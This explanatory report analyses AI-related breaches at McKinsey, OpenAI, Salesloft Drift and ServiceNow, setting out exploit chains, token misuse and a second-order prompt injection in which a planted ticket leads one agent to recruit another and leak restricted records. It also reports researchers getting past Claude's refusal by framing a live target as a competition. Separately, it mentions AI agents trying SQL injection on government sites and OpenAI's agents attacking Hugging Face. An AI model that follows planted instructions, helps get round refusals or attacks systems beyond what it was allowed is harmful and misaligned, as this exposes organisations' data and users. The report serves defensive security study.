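CodeWall's timeline starts on Saturday 28 February, when its agent found the injection and documented 27 findings. CodeWall emailed a summary to McKinsey's security team on Sunday 1 March. McKinsey's head of information security replied on Monday and asked for detailed evidence. That day the company closed the unauthenticated endpoints, took a development environment offline and removed the API documentation from public view. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the alert came at the end of February,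 slightly earlier than CodeWall's date. McKinsey's phrase "within hours" fits CodeWall's dates if McKinsey counts from Monday, when it confirmed the problem.

Requiring a login at those endpoints would have stopped strangers, but it would not have fixed the injection flaw. Any employee with a valid account could still have sent altered field names until McKinsey corrected the command. CodeWall's timeline doesn't mention that correction, though its post says the company confirmed before publication that all issues were fixed. Neither company explains what part the development environment played.

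CodeWall published its post on 9 March, nine days after the discovery. Kiledjian considers that too short for McKinsey to complete a forensic review, look for similar flaws and rule out earlier attackers. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post and agreed to the date. If that is true, it answers much of Kiledjian's complaint, and McKinsey had a chance to object to the numbers. But if nine days was too short for a forensic review, that also casts doubt on the forensic result that McKinsey, according to D'Angelo, was already citing to The Register on 9 March.

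Whether CodeWall had permission is also disputed. Price says that following McKinsey's disclosure policy counted, "in our view", as explicit authorisation to test. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) describes the policy as an invitation to probe designated systems. Kiledjian points out that nobody has shown Lilli was one of those systems, and McKinsey's phrase "any other unauthorized third party" suggests that the company considers CodeWall unauthorised.

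### What the agent changed about speed

Price told The Stack that the attack took two hours and cost $20 in language model fees. He also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, which McKinsey has not confirmed. The Financial Times reports that Price was CodeWall's only employee. If his figures are roughly right, one person could afford to try the same attack on hundreds of companies.

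The two-hour figure is somewhat doubtful. Kiledjian notes that "blind" SQL injection, in which the database doesn't display its results, is usually slow because the attacker must extract information piece by piece. CodeWall calls its fifteen attempts blind, yet says each error message revealed more about the command. Such detailed error messages would make the work much faster, and they were also a weakness themselves. Without a log of the session, outsiders can't tell when the two hours began or what the agent had completed by the end.

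The agent's independence is also easy to overstate. CodeWall says the agent suggested McKinsey as a target by itself. Price gave The Stack a fuller account, saying he had asked a model to find high-profile organisations that had public disclosure policies and met a few other conditions. He then let the attack proceed.

An AI agent was well suited to finding this flaw. The work required trying every documented endpoint, noticing that an error message repeated a field name, understanding why that mattered and repeatedly adjusting the request. A skilled human tester could do this, but with two weeks and a long list of systems to test, might not spend hours on the endpoint that saves searches. An agent can also repeat the work cheaply whenever the company changes its software.

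CodeWall's later cases are weaker evidence that agents find subtle flaws. *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes an endpoint at Boston Consulting Group that accepted database commands from anyone, so CodeWall's agent didn't need SQL injection. In *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the agent got into a system at the consulting firm Bain within 18 minutes, using a username and password that Bain had left in a public file on its website. CodeWall concedes that any scanner could have flagged the password. It also doesn't say how many other companies its agent attacked without success, so the three successes are little evidence of how often the method works.

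Not all such attempts come from security firms. *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, October 2026) reports apparent attacks by AI agents on the websites of the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. The agents seem to have tried SQL injection while looking for public data, and researchers linked some of them to OpenAI.

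## How a flaw in OpenAI's public forum opened employees' ChatGPT accounts

In July 2026, three security researchers broke into OpenAI's public help forum and from there reached a private repository of the company's source code, without needing an employee's password. People sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and the access tokens on its server also worked on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At least one employee had connected Codex to the company's code on GitHub.

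The researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, work for Hacktron, a security start-up. They published their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. OpenAI agrees that there were two flaws, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. One was in Discourse, the service that hosts the forum, and the other was in OpenAI's own login system. But The Hacker News, a security news site, notes that OpenAI has not publicly described the login flaw, so outsiders have to piece together what went wrong from scattered remarks.

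### From the forum to ChatGPT

Discourse used a library called libheif to decode certain uploaded photos. The installed copy lacked a fix that libheif's developers had made the previous year but had not labeled as a security fix. A specially made image could therefore corrupt the server's memory and let the researchers run their own programs on the server.

That gave the researchers control of the forum and access to its users' tokens. Mint says they were surprised that the tokens worked on ChatGPT, but Hacktron says the team had studied how OpenAI's services connected, suspected that the forum's login would lead into other products, and attacked the forum to test the idea. If Hacktron's account is right, outsiders could suspect the weakness before they had broken into anything.

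Having signed in to the forum was enough to put someone's ChatGPT account at risk, even if they never opened a message or clicked a link. Hacktron says this applied to any user, so customers' accounts were exposed as well as employees'. The only accounts it reports taking over belonged to several employees, and it says it used one of those accounts to reach the code.

### Audience and scope

Two limits, audience and scope, should keep a stolen token from working everywhere. The audience is the service that should accept the token, and the scope is what its holder may do there.

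Suppose a university gives students one login for the library, their exam records and a discussion board run by an outside firm. When a student signs in to the board, the login service issues a token with "discussion board" as its audience and "read name and email address" as its scope. The service also signs the token cryptographically, so changing either entry makes it invalid.

A thief then breaks into the board, copies the token and presents it to the exam-records server. That server should compare the token's audience with its own name and refuse the token. If its developers forgot that check, the scope should still restrict the thief to the student's name and email address. Either limit would protect the exam results, as long as the server enforces it.

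A forum needs a login only to identify who is posting. It has no reason to start chats or edit code on that person's behalf. It is also a likely place for tokens to be stolen, since it accepts text and pictures from the public, and in OpenAI's case another company hosted it. If the tokens had been properly limited, an intruder who controlled the forum could have impersonated its members only on the forum.

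It isn't certain whether the tokens' scope or their audience was the limit that failed at OpenAI. The company says it "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens", which is a change of scope. OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, also attributes the flaw to excessive permissions. But if ChatGPT accepted the forum's tokens directly, either their audience was too broad or ChatGPT did not check it, so both limits may have failed.

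The researchers may also have exchanged the tokens instead of presenting them directly. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, writes that the forum login could be "turned into" ChatGPT and Codex sessions. If they did exchange the tokens, OpenAI's login service should have refused.

Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* attributes the breach to the forum's login system failing to isolate sessions from OpenAI's other services. That seems wrong, because a forum does not control which tokens ChatGPT accepts. Trent reports Hacktron's view that OpenAI was at fault and that a break-in at any other site on the same login path would have had the same result.

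### How connectors spread the damage

A stolen ChatGPT session can give access to its owner's past conversations and connected services. When an employee links Codex to GitHub, GitHub issues a token that Codex uses to read code and propose changes on the employee's behalf. Anyone who takes over the employee's Codex session can use it to do the same.

The thief doesn't need to see the GitHub token. GitHub receives a valid token from an application the employee approved, with a request for something the employee is allowed to do. GitHub's checks on the token's audience and scope can work correctly and still let the request through. A second factor on the GitHub account doesn't help much either, because the employee normally supplies it only when setting up the connector.

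Mint says that the forum tokens "could also be used" to access OpenAI's GitHub. The tokens probably gave this access through ChatGPT rather than directly, since the article describes the researchers using ChatGPT as their interface, and Hacktron lists GitHub as a service connected to the stolen account.

However strictly OpenAI protected its GitHub accounts, its code was therefore only as safe as the least secure site whose tokens gave access to ChatGPT. The same applies to any other service an employee has connected. Hacktron says it could "theoretically" have reached Slack and email, depending on what each person had linked. Tom's Hardware goes further and says the hijacked account was directly linked to both. OffSeq says nobody has confirmed any access to Slack.

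The security company BeyondTrust had already found a separate flaw that exposed the GitHub tokens Codex uses. Its *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* explains that an attacker could hide a command in the name of a code branch, and Codex would run it and reveal the user's token. BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI issued a first patch within a week and further fixes by late January, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026).

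### The pull request and what the researchers read

To prove their access, the researchers opened a pull request, a proposed code change that other developers can review before accepting. They told the assistant to edit a documentation file, adding the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (proof of concept) and links to two team members' X accounts. Nobody at OpenAI accepted the change.

The researchers showed that they could suggest a change to the repository under an employee's name, but not that they could alter the company's software. Trent calls this a "demonstrated write path", which is true only in a limited sense. Still, a reviewer might look less closely at a harmful change that seemed to come from a trusted colleague than at one from a stranger.

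People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that the repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient. They did not think it contained the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

According to Mint, the researchers could read files there but stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data. They say they avoided looking closely enough to be sure what the repository was for. Tom's Hardware reports that they did not study or download the source code.

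OpenAI's review of GitHub found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. A record of a code change usually contains some of the code itself, not just metadata such as file names and dates, so this finding is slightly less reassuring than the researchers' account, though both can be true. A coding agent often looks through a repository and its recent changes before proposing a new one, so the reads may have been a by-product of the pull request.

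The finding also covers only GitHub. In its statement to reporters, OpenAI didn't say whether anyone opened the employees' past ChatGPT conversations, which might discuss unreleased products, or whether it had searched for earlier misuse of forum tokens by other people. The only confirmed access in this case is the "limited reads", which covered much less than the flaw exposed.

### From the first look to the fix

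Hacktron started examining the forum's image uploads on 23 July and reached the repository on 25 July, in under 72 hours. Its log gives the events of the second date in UTC:

| Time on 25 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers take control of the forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme |
| 13:30–15:30 | They enter employees' accounts, open the pull request, add it to their report and stop |
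| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |

The fix came about 14 hours after the first report. Tom's Hardware says the researchers opened the pull request before reporting anything, but according to the log, they reported first. Hacktron says the team had by then already confirmed that the problem affected more than one product.

It is debatable whether the researchers should have continued after reporting the flaw. A pull request in the company's own code is hard for a busy security team to dismiss, and the researchers also messaged friends at OpenAI to make sure somebody saw it. But they entered the accounts of employees who had not agreed to a test, when OpenAI already had the report. It is unclear from the log whether the extra proof made OpenAI act faster.

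OpenAI paid a bounty of $6,500 on 1 September. In a comment that Hacktron published with its log, OpenAI said that the award was for the finding on OpenAI's side, and that the bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* is therefore only partly right to say that the researchers were taking part in the programme, as is Tom's Hardware, which says much the same.

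Trent thinks the sum is far too small for a method that led to employees' accounts and the company's code. A criminal buyer might well have paid more, but bounty programmes don't have to match that price because they offer legal money and public credit.

Accounts differ on when Discourse fixed its part. Discourse told the Wall Street Journal that it did so on 25 July, the day it learned of the bug. Hacktron says Discourse replied on 26 July, had a fix ready on 27 July and published an advisory on 28 July. Discourse also began running image processing in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the harm if a malicious file takes over the decoder.

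### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. It needed to do both because the new limits might not have applied to tokens that someone had already copied. It also had to end the sessions because a thief who had used a forum token to start a ChatGPT session could have stayed logged in after OpenAI revoked the token.

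In its statement, OpenAI mentions only the forum's tokens, so it's unclear from the statement whether other sites' tokens got the same treatment. They needed it if Hacktron is right that other sites on the same login path could have led to the same takeover.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that after this intrusion and July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, the company took a quarter of its production engineers off their projects to work on defence. He said they found and fixed "a number of serious issues". Brockman's *The Defender’s Window* describes using AI models to search continuously for accounts with too many privileges and for unintended trust between systems. A forum token that opens ChatGPT is an example of both problems.

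### What Claude did, and what it cost

The researchers attacked the forum using Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They first used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to qualified security practitioners. It found that the forum's image library lacked certain fixes, but over several sessions it could not produce a reliable attack against Discourse's real settings. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which produced a working exploit in about three hours, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*.

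The newer model clearly made a difference to the first step of the attack. But as Trent points out, the researchers themselves chose OpenAI as the target, found the login flaw and decided to stop at a harmless pull request. He adds that the model refused to write attacks on live remote systems, so the team presented the target as a hacking-competition exercise. Anyone who controlled the forum could use its tokens to get into ChatGPT, however they had gained that control.

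TechRadar quotes the researchers as saying that the OpenAI and Discourse work took an agent a few days and people "just a few hours". The researchers spent less than $3,000 on model fees over two months of research into the same image library at several companies, including Slack, Zoom and Meta, so the attack on OpenAI must account for only part of that total. The total also excludes the three researchers' pay and doesn't reflect the experience they used to decide where to look.

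Criminals may be able to buy similar help. The security firm ThreatDown told the Wall Street Journal that illicit access to the kind of Claude account Hacktron used sells on online forums for as little as $800. Hacktron says its team sent thousands of images during its two-month campaign and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them, yet it knows of only one company in the campaign that noticed the activity, the online-shop platform Shopify.

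## The theft of Drift chatbot tokens and the customer data they opened

In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens to copy customer data out of Salesforce, where many businesses keep their sales and support records. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Google and Drift's owner, Salesloft, have both confirmed the theft. In the McHire, Lilli and OpenAI forum incidents, by contrast, researchers broke in and then reported the flaws.

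The thieves broke into Salesloft's systems, took the tokens and used them to query Salesforce directly. They did not manipulate Drift's language model, because they never needed to send the chatbot a message. This was a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder breaks into a supplier to reach its customers.

### Why a website chatbot holds a key to the sales database

Companies use Drift to turn conversations with website visitors into sales leads in Salesforce (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). If a visitor asks a software company's chatbot about prices at three in the morning, the chatbot has to save the visitor's name and question in Salesforce, and may also need to check whether the visitor's employer is already a customer. No employee is available at that hour to log in for the chatbot, so it needs lasting access of its own.

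An administrator grants that access once. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the administrator logs in to Salesforce from Drift's settings and authorises the connection. Salesforce then issues tokens to Drift under OAuth, the standard for this kind of delegated access. Drift sends an access token with each request, and that token usually expires within hours. Drift also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without the administrator. A refresh token may work for months, or until someone revokes it, so it is more useful to a thief. The thieves took both kinds, according to The Hacker News (2025).

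Multi-factor authentication didn't help because the administrator enters a second factor only when setting up the connection, as with the GitHub connector in the OpenAI case. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) warns that an authorised app can bypass multi-factor checks, password resets and login monitoring. Because Salesforce issues the tokens, the app's activity can look like normal traffic from a trusted partner. The warning concerns a different gang, which tricked employees into approving a malicious app, but the same reasoning applies to tokens stolen from a legitimate app.

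### From the code repositories to the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, and published summaries of its findings. According to these summaries, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025, about five months before Salesloft announced a problem. The intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub runs. They also copied secrets from environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs and where developers often keep passwords and keys.

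The intruders then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders first got into the GitHub account. Mandiant's final summary, current as of 30 September, doesn't explain it either.

According to SC Media's *Over 1.5B Salesforce records impacted by ShinyHunters’ Salesloft Drift hack*, ShinyHunters, an extortion group that claims the theft, says it found the Drift tokens in Salesloft's source code using TruffleHog, a free tool that searches code for passwords and keys. Salesloft says the tokens came from AWS. Mandiant's investigation supports Salesloft's account, which is also more plausible because a service would normally keep thousands of changing customer tokens in a database. TruffleHog could still have found a key to the AWS environment,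 and Salesloft says it replaced secrets found in the code as part of the clean-up.

According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft says the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. That is true only if "Drift" means the chatbot program alone, because Drift's cloud environment held many customers' tokens in a form an intruder could use. The repairs covered that environment as well as GitHub.

### The search for passwords in support records

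*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves queried records of customer accounts, possible sales, users and support cases. They often counted the records of each kind before exporting the ones they wanted.

GTIG thinks the attackers' main aim was to collect credentials. Once they had the data, they searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud service that stores large business datasets. A sales database can contain credentials in its support tickets. For example, a customer whose website stops working may paste in a log or settings file that includes a working key. The key stays in the record after the support agent closes the ticket.

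The thieves deleted their query jobs afterwards, but this did not affect the logs. Salesloft also told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of IP addresses, so any successful connection that used a Drift token from another address was suspect. This helped victims find the theft, but Salesforce had accepted the tokens from unlisted addresses when it happened.

### The revocation and the finding on Google Workspace

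On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. This ended the thieves' access to Salesforce, two days after the last theft that GTIG had dated. In a notice that day, Salesloft said it had detected a "security issue" and asked administrators to reconnect Drift. It said customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. As KrebsOnSecurity points out, the notice didn't mention the token theft.

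That reassurance proved wrong on 28 August, when GTIG reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connects the product to mailboxes. They had used these tokens on 9 August to access mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Only mailboxes that a company had specifically connected to Drift were at risk. Google revoked the tokens and switched off the connection. Elastic, a software company, investigated even though it had received no warning that it was affected. It found that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts, although its Salesforce records were untouched.

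KrebsOnSecurity says the thieves also stole valid tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. GTIG was more cautious and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft later confirmed the theft of tokens for customers' "technology integrations" but didn't name the integrations. GTIG confirmed the use of stolen tokens only against Salesforce and Google Workspace.

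Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they had created in those services, and Salesloft had to ask them to revoke the keys. Salesforce blocked Drift altogether on 28 August. Salesloft took the chatbot offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September, but IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) reported in February that Salesforce still had not let Drift reconnect. Mandiant's final summary dates the end of the intrusion to 5 September, 16 days after the OAuth tokens were revoked, but does not describe any activity by the intruders in that time.

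### How many organisations lost data

Austin Larsen, an analyst at GTIG, told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were "potentially impacted", according to Cyber Jill in *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. This is the figure usually cited, but it is not a count of confirmed thefts. By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). A tracker cited by IT Brew lists HackerOne, Workday, Dynatrace and Qualys among the companies affected. The true number of thefts probably lies between the two figures, since many companies have no duty or wish to announce one.

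ShinyHunters claims to have stolen 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, according to a BleepingComputer report carried by Dissent (2025) in *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks*. The number of companies is close to GTIG's figure, but ShinyHunters made its claim about three weeks after that figure became public and could have based it on that. No outside count supports the number of records, which is also a poor measure of how many people the theft affected, because one customer may have a contact record and a dozen support cases. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* nevertheless repeats both figures as fact.

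The lowest estimate, roughly 100 organisations, deserves little weight. It comes from *Cyber Threat Landscape* (Voci, 2026), a slide presentation by a Cloudflare employee, but Cloudflare's own account of the breach puts the number in the hundreds. The slides also state that the stolen customer records contained no tokens, although Cloudflare had found more than a hundred in them.

### What Cloudflare had to find, replace and disclose

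Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, used Drift so visitors to its own site could contact it. Cloudflare's detailed account (2025) shows how much work the theft created for the company, even though the thieves had not broken into its own services.

The thieves entered Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant on 12 August and listed the types of records it held. Over the next two days they ran a broad query on support cases, counted accounts and users, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August they switched to a different server and exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

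Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft on 23 August, six days after the export and three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. Cloudflare disabled Drift's account and removed all Salesloft software from its systems. It then disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce, in case the thieves had found a way to move between them, and reconnected the services with new secrets. It now replaces those secrets every week.

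Besides cutting off the thieves' access, Cloudflare had to work out what they had learned. The stolen text included the subject and body of each support case and the customer's contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare wrote programs to search the text for strings that were formatted like keys or looked unusually random, and found 104 API tokens it had issued to customers. It replaced all of them and says it has seen no suspicious activity connected with them.

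Cloudflare could replace only the credentials it controlled. Customers had to change any others themselves, such as the password to their own database if they had pasted it into a support ticket. Cloudflare therefore told customers to treat any log, token or password they had shared in a support case as compromised, and explained how to download their old cases and check. On 2 September, ten days after learning of the theft, it notified the affected customers by email and in their dashboards and published an account of the incident. It accepted responsibility for choosing the tool and apologised.

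According to Cloudflare's log, on 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's tenant, the thieves tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers. The attempt failed because the token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the thieves got it, but says another Drift customer is one possible source. If so, a company that had never used Drift could have had a working token stolen through a supplier that used it.

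Token scope, one of the two limits discussed in the OpenAI case, also matters here. A chatbot that takes enquiries from visitors may need to create support cases, but it probably does not need to export the text of all the old ones. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each outside application only the access it needs.

### Who took the data and what happened to it

The thieves' identity remains uncertain. GTIG calls them UNC6395, a label for activity it has not tied to a known group, and Cloudflare calls them GRUB1. On 1 September 2025, KrebsOnSecurity quoted Larsen as saying there was no compelling evidence that ShinyHunters was responsible. He thought the people boasting about the theft on Telegram knew only what was already public. The FBI's alert of 12 September also lists UNC6395 separately from UNC6040, the gang whose victims received extortion emails in ShinyHunters' name. In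 February 2026, IT Brew still described the Drift thieves as reportedly separate from ShinyHunters, although Cory Michal of the security vendor AppOmni told it the two might overlap.

Voci's slides say the attacker is based in Russia and was possibly after money, but give no evidence for either. In its annual threat report, Cloudflare (2026) describes the attacker as unsophisticated and says the attacker used their own generative AI tool, unrelated to Drift's model, to navigate Salesforce and identify the most valuable tables. The claim about AI is plausible, since Salesforce is complicated and its documentation is public, but Cloudflare doesn't explain how it observed this.

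A later breach is better evidence that criminals have kept using the data. In November 2025, intruders reached Salesforce records through Gainsight, another supplier whose software connects to Salesforce. TechRadar reported that ShinyHunters claimed to have used secrets from the Drift theft to get in, and that Gainsight had confirmed it was a victim of that theft. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce tenants, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025). TechNadu's *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach* reports that the group claimed 285, and almost 1,000 organisations across both campaigns. Its separate claims of 760 for Drift and 285 for Gainsight add up to 1,045, so either some organisations were counted twice or the group's figures are inaccurate.

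In January 2026, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and an extortion demand. IT Brew, citing BleepingComputer, reported that the extortionists were ShinyHunters and were using data from the Drift theft. Even if that is right, ShinyHunters may not have carried out the original theft, because stolen data is often sold or shared.

Michal told IT Brew that the problem lasted so long because revoking Drift's tokens closed only the original route into Salesforce. The keys and passwords that the thieves had found in the records kept working until each affected company replaced them. A company that did not search its old support cases might not know which credentials to replace.

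In September and October 2026, authorities arrested suspects in the Netherlands, Jordan and the United States as part of the ShinyHunters investigation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest* (2026) links the arrests to the theft of FBI employees' data that September but doesn't mention Drift. The court has sealed the main complaint against the man arrested in the United States, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Arrests Executive at Ransomware Negotiation Firm* (2026), so the public can't yet tell whether his case involves the Drift theft.

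## Impersonation and agents that instruct other agents in ServiceNow

Companies use ServiceNow's cloud platform to run help desks and store business records. The same secret worked for every ServiceNow customer that had certain AI features switched on, whereas the Drift thieves needed a separate token for each customer. In October 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security firm AppOmni, reported that an outsider with this secret and an employee's email address could act as that employee and run AI agents with the employee's rights. He named the flaw BodySnatcher, and ServiceNow fixed it within a week.

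In November, Costello also reported that an instruction planted in a help-desk ticket had led one ServiceNow agent to recruit a more capable one. ServiceNow replied that its agents were working as intended and left the feature on.

### An email address in place of a login

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches each request to a fixed workflow, such as resetting a password. Its newer product, Now Assist, adds language-model agents that plan their own steps. Companies can connect Virtual Agent to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees can order a laptop without opening ServiceNow.

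When a message arrives from Slack, ServiceNow has to check that it came through the company's own connection and identify the employee who sent it. According to AppOmni, the first check can rely on a fixed secret, which works like a password for the connection but doesn't verify who sent the message. A feature called auto-linking then matches the sender to a ServiceNow account.

ServiceNow later added connections that let outside programs communicate with its AI agents. It used the same secret for these connections at every customer and set auto-linking to accept an email address without further proof of identity. Anyone with the secret could supply an administrator's email address, and ServiceNow would treat the rest of the conversation as coming from that administrator. Multi-factor authentication and single sign-on did not prevent this, because the attacker never went through the login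 page.

### From sending messages to running agents

Costello considers the risk from these two mistakes alone "relatively minimal". For example, an impostor could ask a human support worker to set up an account for a contractor. But ServiceNow sent all replies to a preset address, so the impostor couldn't read them or hold a conversation.

The flaw was serious because it let outsiders run AI agents. ServiceNow's separate API for outside agents required an account, but Costello found that this API only repackaged each request and placed it in Virtual Agent's queue, where an internal workflow started the chosen agent. An outsider could avoid the account check by sending an equivalent request through Virtual Agent's own API. An agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the user had the right permissions. Costello says people generally believed that someone also had to deploy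 it to a suitable chat channel first.

One of the example agents that ServiceNow shipped to customers could create records in any table, including the tables that list users and their roles. In his demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and told this agent to create a new user and give that user the administrator role. He then set the new account's password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

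The agent asked for approval before each change. Costello couldn't see the requests, but he was posing as the administrator, so he sent the approvals himself.

ServiceNow confirms that the BodySnatcher vulnerability allowed someone without an account to impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date, but this ranking is unreliable because AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow and doesn't compare the flaw with others.

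### Severity, versions and dates

MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical). ServiceNow set that score, and NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* shows no separate assessment by the National Vulnerability Database. There is little reason to think ServiceNow exaggerated, since vendors don't usually gain by overstating their own flaws, and this attack worked over the internet without the attacker having an account or the victim doing anything.

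AppOmni lists these versions:

| Component | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

ServiceNow's entry in the CVE record lists the same fixes as AppOmni but starts the affected range for Now Assist AI Agents at 5.0.26. A company running a slightly earlier release would be safer assuming that AppOmni is right and upgrading.

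Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October, emailed customers that day and credited him in a support article. The CVE record became public more than ten weeks later, on 12 January 2026, giving companies that run their own copies of the software time to update before the details came out.

AppOmni says that cloud customers don't need to do anything, which may be slightly too broad. ServiceNow's advisory, as quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, says the October update went to "the majority of hosted instances" (customer systems that ServiceNow runs). The CVE record adds that ServiceNow provided updates to hosted customers with "unique configurations" and recommends that customers install them promptly.

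ServiceNow says it has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the October patch, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. An assessment that CISA added to the CVE record on 14 January also lists exploitation as "none". This is reassuring but not conclusive, because ServiceNow would have processed an impostor's requests under a real employee's identity, and the CVE record doesn't mention any search of customers' logs. ServiceNow has reported misuse of a separate flaw. SecurityWeek quotes it as saying that it had seen successful queries of some customers' tables and had notified those customers.

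### What ServiceNow repaired

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow replaced the shared secret, so the old one no longer worked, and removed the example agent that Costello had used to make himself an administrator.

Neither AppOmni nor the CVE record makes clear whether each customer now has a different secret, or whether the connections still accept an email address as proof of identity. If the connections still do, anyone who steals the new secret could impersonate people again. Costello recommends requiring a second factor when the system links an outside sender to an account. He also warns that companies may have made the same mistakes in connections they built themselves, which ServiceNow's update would not necessarily fix.

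### The instruction in the ticket

Costello's other finding, which AppOmni calls second-order prompt injection, did not require a stolen secret. In this form of indirect prompt injection, one agent reads the planted text and passes the resulting task to another agent.

The attack depends on agent discovery, a feature that lets Now Assist agents find and use each other even if no one put them in the same workflow. Three default settings made this possible. Both language models that customers could choose for these conversations supported discovery, ServiceNow grouped agents deployed to the same chat assistant into one team, and it marked each published agent as discoverable. When an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searches the team for a discoverable agent that can.

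For his test, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorized tickets, and the other could read, create and change tickets and similar records. He also set up a low-privilege user who could create tickets but not read other people's.

He filed a ticket as that user. Its description contained instructions for any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the new ticket, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself. When the administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the text. The low-privilege user could then read the restricted text in the new ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

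| Step | Who or what acts | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Filing the ticket | Low-privilege user | The user's own, which allow creating tickets |
| Reading it | Categorising agent, for the administrator | The administrator's |
| Choosing a helper | Orchestrator | None of the ticket author's; it looks for discoverable agents on the team |
| Copying the restricted text | Record agent | The administrator's |
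| Reading the copy | Low-privilege user | The user's own, which cover the user's own tickets |

By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who starts the conversation. Here that was the administrator, who was allowed to read and edit both tickets, so every permission check returned the correct result for that user. The system never checked whether the ticket's author, who supplied the instruction, had the same rights. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, in which a second agent provided abilities that the first one lacked.

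The attack also didn't need to send anything outside the company, because it leaked the data through the ticket, so blocking external images and links would not have stopped it. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and, where the system could send email, to mail out the contents of records.

### How much of this was the default

The Hacker News (2025) and AppOmni (2025) both say the attack exploits default configurations. AppOmni does so in its announcement of AgentGuard, a product that it says stops such attacks and that it launched the day it published the finding. The description is accurate for agent discovery. But Costello also writes that the attack succeeds only when an agent's tools can act without a person's approval, and he doesn't say in his post whether the tools in his test were set that way by default or he had changed them.

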